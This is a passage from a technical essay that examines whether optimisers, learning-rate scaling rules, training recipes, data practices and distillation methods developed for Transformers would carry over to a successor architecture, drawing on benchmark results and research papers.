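| Optimisation for particular hardware and training set-ups | About 20× over a crude first version, 3× some months later | Poor for finished code, better for tools and skill |
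| Data, including distillation | Important, no general figure | Good if the successor learns from text |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't measure, such as human feedback, reasoning and tool use | No figure | Good if the successor writes text, otherwise unknown |

A method's failure to carry over does no harm if the new architecture doesn't need it. For example, many methods for handling long texts reduce the memory that full attention needs. Linear attention doesn't have that memory problem, so developers who switch to it could do without those methods.

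Developers regularly lose some of their hardware optimisation even when they keep the same architecture. Byrnes describes a laboratory that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the connections between them are slow, and then needs clever programming to get back to 60%. Engineers have to redo part of this work with each new generation of chips, and a new architecture would add to it.

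Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the computation needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Each new large model can teach a new generation of small ones. If a student model with a different architecture can learn from the same teacher, this benefit depends more on the transfer between them than on either model's architecture.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain 6× of this, better learning algorithms 5×, optimisation 2.5× and better data 8×. If the gains from hardware and data carried over completely to a successor to the Transformer, and those from algorithms and optimisation not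 at all, the training run would cost about $900, still far less than in 2019. The estimate excludes any gains from the invention of the Transformer, because GPT-2 already was one.

Byrnes says he wrote the piece quickly and has never trained a language model. The split for nanochat is his guess at numbers that fit the total, so it shows that his account is possible but doesn't really test it. He also has a stake in the answer, since he expects a successor to need very little refinement.

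A bigger problem is that the size of an efficiency gain doesn't measure the labour behind it. A 10% improvement may take longer to find than a twofold one. Some evidence on labour comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small Transformer to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have made training 33 times faster since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 successive 1% improvements, so at that rate it would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and it covers only a tiny model.

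The 33-fold gain is much larger than the small component gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, since faster code improves times in the contest, but a count of operations doesn't measure speed. Fogelson, replying to readers of the paper, explained that the measure also leaves out parallel training and fine-tuning on instructions. Normalisation slightly reduces the compute needed for training, but it also makes training more stable, which the measure doesn't capture. Know-how that prevents failed runs may have saved developers a great deal of time without showing up as a large compute-equivalent gain.

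### Faster progress in 2026

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares only the most efficient models at each capability level and estimates a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Both measure capability, including gains made after pretraining (the first stage of training, on next-token prediction), whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about threefold a year for pretraining alone.

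Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which the largest runs of 2025 had probably already exceeded. He still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic can train an efficient model with a moderate amount of computation and still need enormous computers for the experiments that make it efficient.

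This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Their results could suggest that a laboratory's reported gains are mostly the old advantage of the Transformer growing with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this effect is probably small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with a projection of last year's methods to larger scale. Both use the Transformer, so its advantage over LSTMs would cancel out. In his hypothetical example, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations to reach a level for which the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, about a threefold gain. Measured at the 2025 compute budget, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

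OpenAI's record of its own pretrained models shows that their error suddenly began to fall much faster in early 2026. The company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives their next-token error on a fixed sample of its code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and seven times as fast after that, by 0.156 a year, whereas standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

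OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the research. It doesn't say how much came from each or whether the architecture changed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Better algorithms may still have contributed a lot, but a curve of error against time can't separate their effect from that of bigger training runs.

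Comparisons between models with nearly the same pretraining error are better evidence about carry-over. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have an error of about 0.904, and o3 has an error of 0.902. On a capabilities index that Anthropic uses, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower error, 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This know-how concerns training more than architecture, so it might carry over to a new architecture. But reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and models built on a new architecture might not be good enough at first.

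Neither METR nor Anthropic has shown which of the recent gains are specific to an architecture. Even dividing the gains perfectly between computation and algorithms would not show this, because "algorithms" includes the design of attention as well as reinforcement learning and the choice of data. To find out, researchers have to apply the same improvement to two architectures and compare the gains.

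## Experiments that move training methods and data between architectures

An optimiser is the easiest piece of know-how to test on a new architecture, because developers can reuse its code unchanged, though the results may be worse. SGD was the usual choice for convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them. It does badly on Transformers, which developers have mostly trained with Adam.

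### Why Adam matters more for some networks

Write *w* for a weight, *g* for its current gradient and η for the learning rate. At each step SGD replaces *w* with *w* − η*g*. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

- *m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*
- *v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²
- *w* ← *w* − η*m*/(√*v* + ε)

The settings β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.95, control how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full version also corrects for the averages starting at zero.) Because of the division, the overall size of a weight's gradients cancels out of Adam's step but not SGD's. AdamW, a common variant, also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

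This matters when some weights need much larger steps than others. Suppose the error is ½(100*w*₁² + *w*₂²), which curves 100 times more steeply along *w*₁. At each step, SGD with learning rate η multiplies *w*₁ by 1 − 100η and *w*₂ by 1 − η. With η above 0.02, *w*₁ swings back and forth and grows without limit. With η at 0.01, *w*₁ reaches zero in one step, but *w*₂ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. Giving each weight its own learning rate would solve the problem immediately, and Adam does something close to that.

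In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of imbalance in real networks. They measured the curvature of each block of weights separately, such as the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers) or the weights that attention uses for its comparisons. Curvature differed far more between blocks in Transformers than in convolutional networks, although the overall curvature of the two looked much the same. Their score for how much the blocks differ was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for an image Transformer. SGD fell further behind Adam as the score rose.

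SGD also lagged on MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention that scored 35, so attention itself is not the cause. SGD performed worse as the researchers made the layers of a small artificial network more unequal. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a later mathematical treatment, shows that for simple quadratic errors, SGD's training time depends on the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature in the whole network, whereas Adam's can depend on the largest such ratio within any one block.

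Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, attribute Adam's advantage more to the data than to the architecture. Text contains a few very common words and many rare ones, which together make up a large part of it. In their simplest model, each word has its own weight, and the word's frequency π scales the gradient. After *t* steps with learning rate η, gradient descent has multiplied the distance to the target by (1 − ηπ)^*t*. The most common word limits how large η can be. If that word is learned in one step, a word a thousand times rarer needs about 700 steps to get halfway. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so the frequency cancels.

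The researchers then trained convolutional networks on data that also had many rare classes. They added about 10,000 new classes, with five examples each, to a standard set of handwritten digits by stamping a barcode on existing images. The original ten classes had about 5,000 examples each, so the rare classes made up half of the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. The two methods did equally well on the unmodified digits. A larger image network behaved the same way when the researchers made some of its classes rare.

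The two teams disagree about image Transformers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues found SGD much worse than Adam there, but Kunstner and colleagues found little difference in training error until they made some classes rare. Neither team claims to have found the only cause. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) adds that gradient size also varies between blocks, and that this variation depends partly on where designers put the normalisation.

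Either explanation makes Adam a sensible first choice for a successor that still predicts words, because the rare words will remain and any network built from very different parts is likely to have uneven curvature. For a system like JEPA, which has no vocabulary, only the explanation based on architecture applies. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing their score before training an unfamiliar design such as Mamba (a network that replaces attention with a memory of fixed size), because developers have little experience choosing an optimiser for it. A simplified version of the score takes almost no time to compute.

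### Muon outside Transformers

Muon became popular as an optimiser for language models, so it is a more current test. It collects the running average of the gradients for a whole matrix of weights, *M*, and replaces it with

*O* = *M*(*M*ᵀ*M*)^(−1/2).

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. *O* keeps the directions of *M* but stretches equally in each, so directions with weak gradients get as large a step as the others. Adam does roughly the same for individual weights. Computing *O* exactly would be slow, so the software approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

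The formula does not refer to attention. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, cite two comparisons in other fields. Schaipp (2025) trained diffusion models on simulated physical systems and found that Muon ended with a substantially lower error than AdamW. Gorishniy and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary networks on 17 datasets of tabular data and found Muon the most consistent of the top performers.

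In their own experiments, Muon trained a graph network, which predicts the properties of molecules from their chemical bonds, in about half the time of the next fastest optimiser, but a second version with different settings never reached the target. Muon applies only to weights that form matrices. Developers have to flatten convolutional filters first, and they use AdamW for embeddings and single lists of weights. A new architecture with few large matrices would therefore benefit less from Muon.

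### One optimiser, many architectures

These experiments come from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that the engineering consortium MLCommons created to compare training algorithms. Each entry has to train several networks to a fixed accuracy on the same hardware, and the fastest wins. Entrants may change the optimiser, its settings and the order of the data, but not the network.

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, explain why a single network isn't enough to compare training algorithms. They changed an image classifier so that the filters in its last block moved one pixel at a time instead of two. With Nesterov, a form of stochastic gradient descent that adds momentum from past gradients, the error rose from 3.8% to 7.3%. With AdamW it rose only from 4.1% to 4.2%, so this small change reversed the ranking of the two algorithms. Raising Nesterov's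 learning rate gradually over the first thousand steps, which is called warm-up, brought its error back to 3.8%.

A second change, adding normalisation layers to a 200-layer network, made it impossible to train with Nesterov at any learning rate tested. Warm-up didn't help this time, but limiting the size of the gradients did, and the error returned to its original 20.9%. Someone who knew the optimiser but neither of these techniques would probably have concluded that the new architecture was bad, even though knowing both would have avoided almost all of the loss in accuracy.

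The same risk applies to any successor architecture that researchers have already tried and rejected. Dahl and colleagues point out that we should expect Adam to work well on architectures whose designers trained them with Adam. Designs that didn't suit today's optimisers are less likely to have survived, so these optimisers look more general than they are.

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams and used eight tasks, from predicting clicks on adverts to reconstructing MRI scans. In one track, an entry could try five settings per task and count the best. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, Distributed Shampoo, was about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned version of Adam. Like Muon, Shampoo adjusts whole matrices. In the other track, entries got no such tuning, and only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline,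 by about 8%.

Neither winner was fastest on every task. Shampoo led on two of the eight, and on translation it took over twice as long as the fastest entry. It won because it trained most of the networks reliably. The percentages are also rough, since the organisers counted a failed run as if it had succeeded just after the time limit. Still, the best entries worked well after small changes to the networks, such as a new activation function, so they were not merely tuned to eight particular designs.

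The 2026 round was stricter. It added a language model as a ninth task and required each of its 13 entries to use the same settings on every task, except for the number of examples per step. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, but it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. No entry reached the target on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015. Many failures were near misses, and when every target was made 10% easier, six entries succeeded on ResNet-50.

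Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 groups of settings for each of four optimisers on all nine tasks to see how much tuning matters. The scores below are average speeds, where 1 means reaching the target at the time limit and 2 means reaching it in half that time. NAdamW is a close relative of AdamW. DiLoCo adds an occasional larger correction to AdamW's steps, and AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of the gradients.

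| Optimiser | Best settings for each task | Best shared settings | Share of speed kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% |

Muon scores 31% higher than NAdamW with separate tuning but 6% lower with shared settings. The newer optimiser's advantage therefore disappears unless developers retune it, so they mainly carry over the knowledge that Muon is worth tuning.

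This is a harsh test because the shared settings have to suit nine very different networks, while the developers of a successor would need to tune for only one. But they could easily go wrong if they guessed the settings. Of the 100 groups of settings for Muon, 71 scored 0.2 or less, as did 70 of those for NAdamW. Only one of DiLoCo's scored that low, but this may be because the researchers varied its main learning rate over a factor of about three, compared with a thousand for Muon.

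Two of the tasks come close to a direct test of architecture. Both train a network to recognise speech from the same recordings, but one uses Conformer, which combines attention with convolutions, and the other uses DeepSpeech, which has LSTM layers. The learning rates of the five best NAdamW runs for Conformer barely overlapped with those for DeepSpeech. Dahl and colleagues had found something similar across eight tasks. For each of four optimisers, every group of settings they tried was at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best settings for that task.

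### Learning rates from small models

If developers can't copy a learning rate from an old architecture to its successor, they have to find a new rate. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules for extrapolating the learning rate from small models to larger ones.

A unit in a hidden layer of width *n* adds up *n* products *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, where the *x*ⱼ are its inputs. At the start of training the weights are random, so the products partly cancel. If each weight has a typical size of 1/√*n*, the sum has about the same size however wide the layer is.

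Adam's first training step moves a unit's sum further in a wider layer. The gradient of *w*ⱼ is δ*x*ⱼ, where δ is how fast the error rises with the sum. The step changes each weight by η in the direction opposite to its gradient, which changes the product *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ by η|*x*ⱼ|, with the same sign for every *j*. The changes don't cancel, so the sum moves by about *n*η times the typical size of an input. If that size is 1 and η is 0.001, the sum moves by 0.26 in a layer of width 256 and by 2.05 in one of width 2,048. A learning rate that was right for the small model is therefore eight times too high for the large one.

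The remedy is to make the learning rate of hidden layers proportional to 1/*n*. The first layer doesn't need this, because the number of inputs to the network stays the same as the model gets wider. The last layer needs both the smaller learning rate and smaller starting weights. Attention also has to divide its comparison scores by the length of the lists it compares, instead of by the square root of that length as Transformers normally do, again because the numbers stop cancelling after training. SGD needs different rules, since its steps also depend on the size of the gradients, which changes with width.

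*Tensor Programs V* (2022) derived these rules for Adam and tested them. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained with settings found on a 40-million-parameter model, beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. The method also worked on a convolutional network. Without it, the best learning rate for a simple network shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

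The method then failed on ordinary language models. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) report in *u-μP* that some of the original experiments were unusual in using a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. When they trained models in the style of Llama, Meta's family of language models, the best learning rate changed with width. They fixed this by removing the trainable weights from the normalisation layers and making weight decay independent of the learning rate.

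Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, had already found the problem with normalisation. The rules worked in most of his tests, including one with models of up to 10 billion parameters, but they failed with trainable normalisation weights, the usual form of weight decay, or the usual scaling of attention. The attention failure went away when he used more precise arithmetic and averaged over three runs. So even without a new architecture, researchers took about two years to discover which routine details the theory had left out.

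At larger scale, a cruder method than μP may work better: fitting a formula for the learning rate to smaller runs. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They chose one learning rate with an extended version of μP and another with a fitted formula, in which the best rate is proportional to *N*^(−0.22) × *D*^(−0.35) for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. Doubling the model size lowers the rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. The models that used the formula did clearly better on knowledge tests in English and Chinese. A new architecture would probably need different exponents, but its developers could fit them with the same procedure.

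### When the theory doesn't cover the architecture

State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a closer test of whether know-how would carry over to a successor architecture. Like linear attention, they pass a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. In 2024 Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues showed that three of Mamba's operations violate the assumptions behind μP. They derived separate rules for state space models and confirmed them in experiments with SGD. This suggested that such rules had to be worked out again for each architecture.

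Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, found that the rules made for state space models may not have been necessary in practice. They trained a pure Transformer, a pure Mamba model and five hybrids at three widths each. With the original μP rules and AdamW, the same learning rate was best in all 21 cases. With the rules made for state space models, the best rate changed with width in all six architectures that contained Mamba. With no special rules, it changed with width in all seven.

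The result held for much larger differences in size. A learning rate found on a hybrid with 58 million parameters was also the best one tested for a version with 624 million. The result also held for Nemotron-H, a hybrid that Nvidia designed independently. In that case, reusing a small model's learning rate without μP raised the error by 1.9%.

Seo and colleagues attribute this to the division by √*v* in Adam's update rule. As the model gets wider, the gradients in Mamba's memory change differently from those in the rest of the network. With SGD, the balance between the two sets of updates shifted by 342% between widths of 128 and 512. With AdamW it shifted by 21%, about as much as repeated runs differ by chance. The special rules corrected for the imbalance a second time, which raised the shift to 436%.

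The theory was therefore too pessimistic here, because an older piece of know-how made up for the gap. Every set of rules, including the one that worked, failed the usual check on μP, which tests whether the numbers inside the network stay the same size as it gets wider. Researchers who relied on the theory and this check would have rejected a method that carried over almost perfectly.

Copying the learning rate without μP would have worked less well, because at a width of 256 the best value was 0.01 for pure Mamba and 0.003 for the Transformer. Under μP, the best value was 1.0 for both. Part of the apparent difference between the architectures may therefore come from scaling the learning rate poorly.

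The "0.0%" gaps in this study are less exact than they look, because the learning rates in the main test were about a factor of three apart and a small drift wouldn't show. Most runs were short, and the team didn't test mixture-of-experts models. Muon's learning rate did not carry over with the optimizer's own recommended scaling, which is consistent with its poor results with shared settings in AlgoPerf. Developers of commercial hybrids also still tune by hand. For Falcon-H1, a family of hybrids with up to 34 billion parameters, they adjusted 35 separate multipliers, mainly to keep training stable and improve performance.

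### Old networks with new recipes

A training recipe combines an optimiser and its settings, the length of training, and techniques such as distorting images so that the network never sees exactly the same one twice. In the clearest experiments on recipes, researchers train an old architecture with a modern recipe to see how much of the apparent progress in architecture design remains.

The standard examples come from image recognition. ResNet-50 originally classified about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly. In *ResNet Strikes Back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the same network for much longer with newer methods and reached 80.4%. Similarly, according to Dahl and colleagues, most of the gain that a 2019 paper attributed to a new design, EfficientNet, came from better training.

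In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of the training recipe and the network design separately. They first trained ResNet-50 with a recipe borrowed from image Transformers, which raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, from 76.1% to 78.8%. Then they redesigned the network step by step, still without attention, until it became ConvNeXt. The redesign added 3.2 points, bringing accuracy to 82.0%, slightly more than a Transformer using similar compute. The split between recipe and design depends on the recipe, since the longer one in *ResNet Strikes Back* gained over four points without any redesign.

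The split between training recipe and architecture is less clear for recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) made these networks competitive with state space models on tests with long inputs by simplifying the memory update, choosing its starting values carefully and adding normalisation. Starting values are usually part of the recipe, but these only make sense for the new kind of memory, so one can't credit the gain to the recipe or the architecture alone.

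These experiments are good evidence that training recipes can transfer between architectures, but they tested the easier direction, applying new recipes to an old architecture. People had studied ResNets for years and knew what a well-trained one looked like. Developers of a successor architecture would be applying old recipes to a network that nobody understands yet.

Narang and colleagues (2021) found much less carry-over in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt many published improvements to the Transformer in one shared codebase, and most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly either minor changes or ones originally developed in that codebase. Since the architecture had hardly changed, the original gains may have depended on settings or details of the code, or been partly luck.

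AlgoPerf's 2026 round has newer examples of both problems. Two teams' implementations of the same algorithm, Schedule-Free AdamW, one in PyTorch and one in JAX, reached the targets on different sets of tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues think this happened because the two libraries run the tasks at different speeds.

Schedule-Free AdamW, an optimiser from 2024, also failed badly on ResNet-50 at first, for a reason not obvious from its formula. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, a 2015 method that records average values inside the network during training and uses them afterwards. Schedule-Free AdamW calculates gradients with one set of weights, but the final model uses another, an average over the course of training. The recorded values therefore belonged to the wrong weights. An extra calculation every third step corrected this and made training stable, though it still fell short of the target.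 The fix is simple, but someone first had to work out that the optimiser conflicted with batch normalisation.

### What happens to the data

A text collection is less tied to the details of a network than a learning rate is. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) tested whether its effects also hold across architectures. They plotted models' errors on one set of text against their errors on another. Models trained on the same data fell close to a single line, whether they were Transformers like Llama or state space models like Mamba. Changing the training data moved the line, while changing the architecture, size or optimiser settings had little effect.

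If two such models predict ordinary web text equally well, they will probably do about equally well on other material. This suggests that a better mix of training text would improve both. It doesn't show that they need the same amount of computation to predict equally well, because the line only relates one error to another.

In a small example, Seo and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a Transformer of similar size, on six language tests. The published versions, trained on 300 billion tokens, averaged 51.7% and 48.2%. When retrained on 5 billion tokens from a different collection, the models averaged 41.9% and 42.4%. The change of data lowered their scores by 9.8 and 5.8 points, more than the largest gap between the architectures (3.5 points), and reversed their order. Much of the drop must come from training on one-sixtieth as much text, so the results are not evidence about the quality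 of either collection.

Advice on how to use the training text carries over less well. Developers of autoregressive models try not to repeat their data much, because after about four passes repeated text helps clearly less than new text. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that diffusion language models keep benefiting from repeated data for about a hundred passes. They attribute this to diffusion training blanking out different words each time, which turns the same sentence into a new exercise.

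A diffusion model needs more computation before it overtakes an autoregressive one, so it has an advantage only when text is scarcer than computing power. In that situation, old data would be more useful to the diffusion model than to the models it was collected for, but the rule about four passes would make developers stop training too early.

Using a language architecture on other kinds of data can require putting the data in order first. In *FM4NPP*, Park, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on particle collisions. They reused Mamba-2, an architecture developed for language, and the idea of learning by predicting parts of the data. But a detector produces a cloud of points in space, which has no natural order, so they divided the detector into boxes, ordered these from the centre outwards and sorted the points inside each box by distance.

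Predicting the next point in this list would have taught the model about the sorting method instead of physics. So the researchers had it predict the nearest points that lie further out, in the direction particles usually fly. They also had to adjust how much each collision counted, because crowded ones were easier to predict and could make training unstable. They generated over 11 million simulated collisions to train on. The resulting model, with up to 188 million parameters, beat the existing methods on all three tests. The architecture and general approach carried over, but the text data and the standard training objective did not.

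A successor that learns from video would be in a similar position, with some advantages. Video is already abundant, and some of it comes with captions or speech that language models could help sort. Developers could reuse their software for downloading files and removing duplicates, but they would need new ways to judge which videos are worth learning from. Text pipelines would be less useful for a system that learns by acting, because its data depend on what it does. Developers can't collect all of that data in advance, and it changes as the system improves. Text could still supply instructions and task descriptions, and language models could write some of the simulations in which the system practises.

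### How far the changes go

Most of these experiments involve the smallest degree of change, a new component. They include moving normalisation layers, replacing attention with Mamba, combining Mamba with attention, and retraining old image networks. Diffusion language models involve the second degree of change, a new objective. AlgoPerf covers a wider range than the other studies because its tasks differ in both objective and data, but each of its networks trains on a fixed dataset towards a known target.

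Only the particle-physics model goes some way towards a new learning regime, because it learns from measurements, but it trains once, on a finished dataset. None of the experiments involves a system that gathers its own experience, keeps learning during use, or uses a new computing basis.

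## Experiments that distil or convert a trained model into another architecture

Developers of a new architecture could also use a trained language model to teach the new system. Both the technique of distillation and the model's knowledge might then carry over. The technique could be useful even if no language model were worth copying, because a large model with the new architecture could teach smaller ones. The knowledge that a particular language model gained over months of training is useful only if the new system can learn it.

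### How a student learns from a teacher

Take the sentence "The river froze because it was" again, with a vocabulary of only three words. The teacher gives "cold" a probability of 0.7, "winter" 0.2 and "icy" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*s*) over all words, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *s* the student's:

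0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851

The result is zero only if the two lists agree. The gradient for each word's score is *s* − *p*, which is −0.2 for "cold" and +0.1 for each of the others, so training raises the score of "cold" and lowers the other two slightly. Ordinary training on a text that continued with "cold" would give gradients of −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. This would push the student towards certainty until it trained on other texts that showed "winter" is possible too. The teacher's list gives the probabilities of all three words at once, which is one reason distillation needs less text.

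Developers can also train a student to match the teacher's internal states. They run both networks on the same text and penalise the squared distance between each student layer's output and that of the matching teacher layer. If the teacher's layer produces (1, −2) and the student's produces (0.5, −1), the penalty is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. This gives every student layer its own target, but it works directly only if the layers correspond and their outputs have the same length.

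It also matters whose text the student trains on. With a fixed collection of text, the student only learns to continue what somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of an error that training didn't prepare the student for, the chance of at least one such error is about 10% in a 100-token answer and almost 100% in 10,000 tokens of reasoning. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher give its probabilities at every position, so the student learns what the teacher would have done after the student's errors.

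### Why linear attention can inherit weights

For each token, attention uses three matrices of weights to calculate a query *q* (what the token is looking for), a key *k* (what other tokens compare with their queries) and a value *v* (the information it passes on). Leaving out a scaling constant, the output of full attention at token *t* is

*o*ₜ = Σᵢ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ / Σᵢ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ),

where *i* runs over all tokens up to *t*. The model has to store every earlier key and value, because the exponential combines each key with a query that doesn't exist yet. Now suppose that some function φ satisfied exp(*q*·*k*) = φ(*q*)·φ(*k*). The top half of the fraction would become

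Σᵢ *v*ᵢ (φ(*k*ᵢ)·φ(*q*ₜ)) = *S*ₜ φ(*q*ₜ), with *S*ₜ = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ φ(*k*ᵢ)ᵀ.

In linear attention, *S* is a table of fixed size, and each new token adds a term to it. Linear attention uses queries, keys and values as full attention does, so developers can copy the matrices that produce them.

*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an exact φ needs infinitely many entries. When *q* and *k* are single numbers, exp(*qk*) = 1 + *qk* + (*qk*)²/2 + …, so φ(*x*) = (1, *x*, *x*²/√2, …). For a weak match with *q* = *k* = 0.5, the first three entries give 1.281, close to the true value of 1.284. For a strong match with *q* = *k* = 2, they give 13, far below the true value of 54.6. A short φ therefore underestimates the strong matches that a model needs to find one particular word in a long text.

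Distilling a Transformer straight into Mamba often fails, so Moudgil and colleagues first trained a small network to approximate φ, then used the resulting linear attention as the starting point for a version of Mamba. Their billion-parameter student had an average next-token error only about 0.01 higher than its teacher's, but it did worse on some tasks that require recalling details from the text. They repeated all their experiments after finding that a programming error had kept part of Mamba from training properly.

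### Cheap conversions and long texts

Conversion can be cheap. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Transformers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family into models without any full attention. They replaced the attention layers with variants of RWKV, a design with a fixed-size memory, and copied everything else, along with any attention matrices that had a counterpart in RWKV.

Training then had three steps and used 350 to 700 million tokens in total, less than 0.005% of the number used to train the teacher. First, each new layer learned to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced, using 100 million tokens. Next, the whole student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, using most of the remaining tokens. Finally, it trained on ordinary next-token prediction with longer passages. Converting the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, cost under $2,000. The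 converted model scored 77.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against the teacher's 83.4%, and about the same as the teacher on several tests of common sense.

In one failed attempt, Goldstein and colleagues gave the new attention layers random starting weights. The results were worse but "surprisingly reasonable", which fits their hypothesis that most facts are in the other layers. Skipping the layer-by-layer step left the student with a higher error, however long it trained. Freezing the copied layers during the second step also made the results worse, so those layers have to adapt to the new ones.

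In *Attention Editing*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the new attention layers random starting weights, because copying the teacher's weights requires the old and new attention to be closely related. They first trained each new layer separately on inputs from the teacher, then trained the whole student, and report competitive performance for models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Copying attention weights therefore seems to reduce the training needed but does not seem essential, at least when developers copy the rest of the network.

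The $2,000 price excludes the work of finding the recipe. An unmodified version of RWKV gave disappointing results. The researchers had to remove a type of normalisation common in such designs because it made models with about 14 billion parameters or more seriously unstable. Some training texts produced a model that used more and more adjectives as it wrote. Goldstein and colleagues say that each new architecture still needs "meticulous testing" before it suits their method.

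A bigger weakness was performance on long texts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, show why the usual tests missed it. They built hybrids in which the number of full-attention layers ranged from one to all but one. Scores on common-sense questions barely changed, and even a student whose attention reached back only 16 tokens did well on them. But on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, scores rose steadily with the number of full-attention layers. Common-sense questions are short enough to fit in a small memory, and linear attention saves hardly any computation on texts of that length.

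Developers who train a hybrid from scratch usually space the full-attention layers evenly. Li and colleagues found that even spacing worked less well in conversion. They restored full attention to one layer at a time, measured how much closer the student came to its teacher, and kept full attention in the layers where it helped most. With full attention in a quarter of the layers, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 0.86 on RULER against its teacher's 0.94, while a student with 1.5 billion scored only 0.54 against its teacher's 0.87.

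### Training on the student's own output

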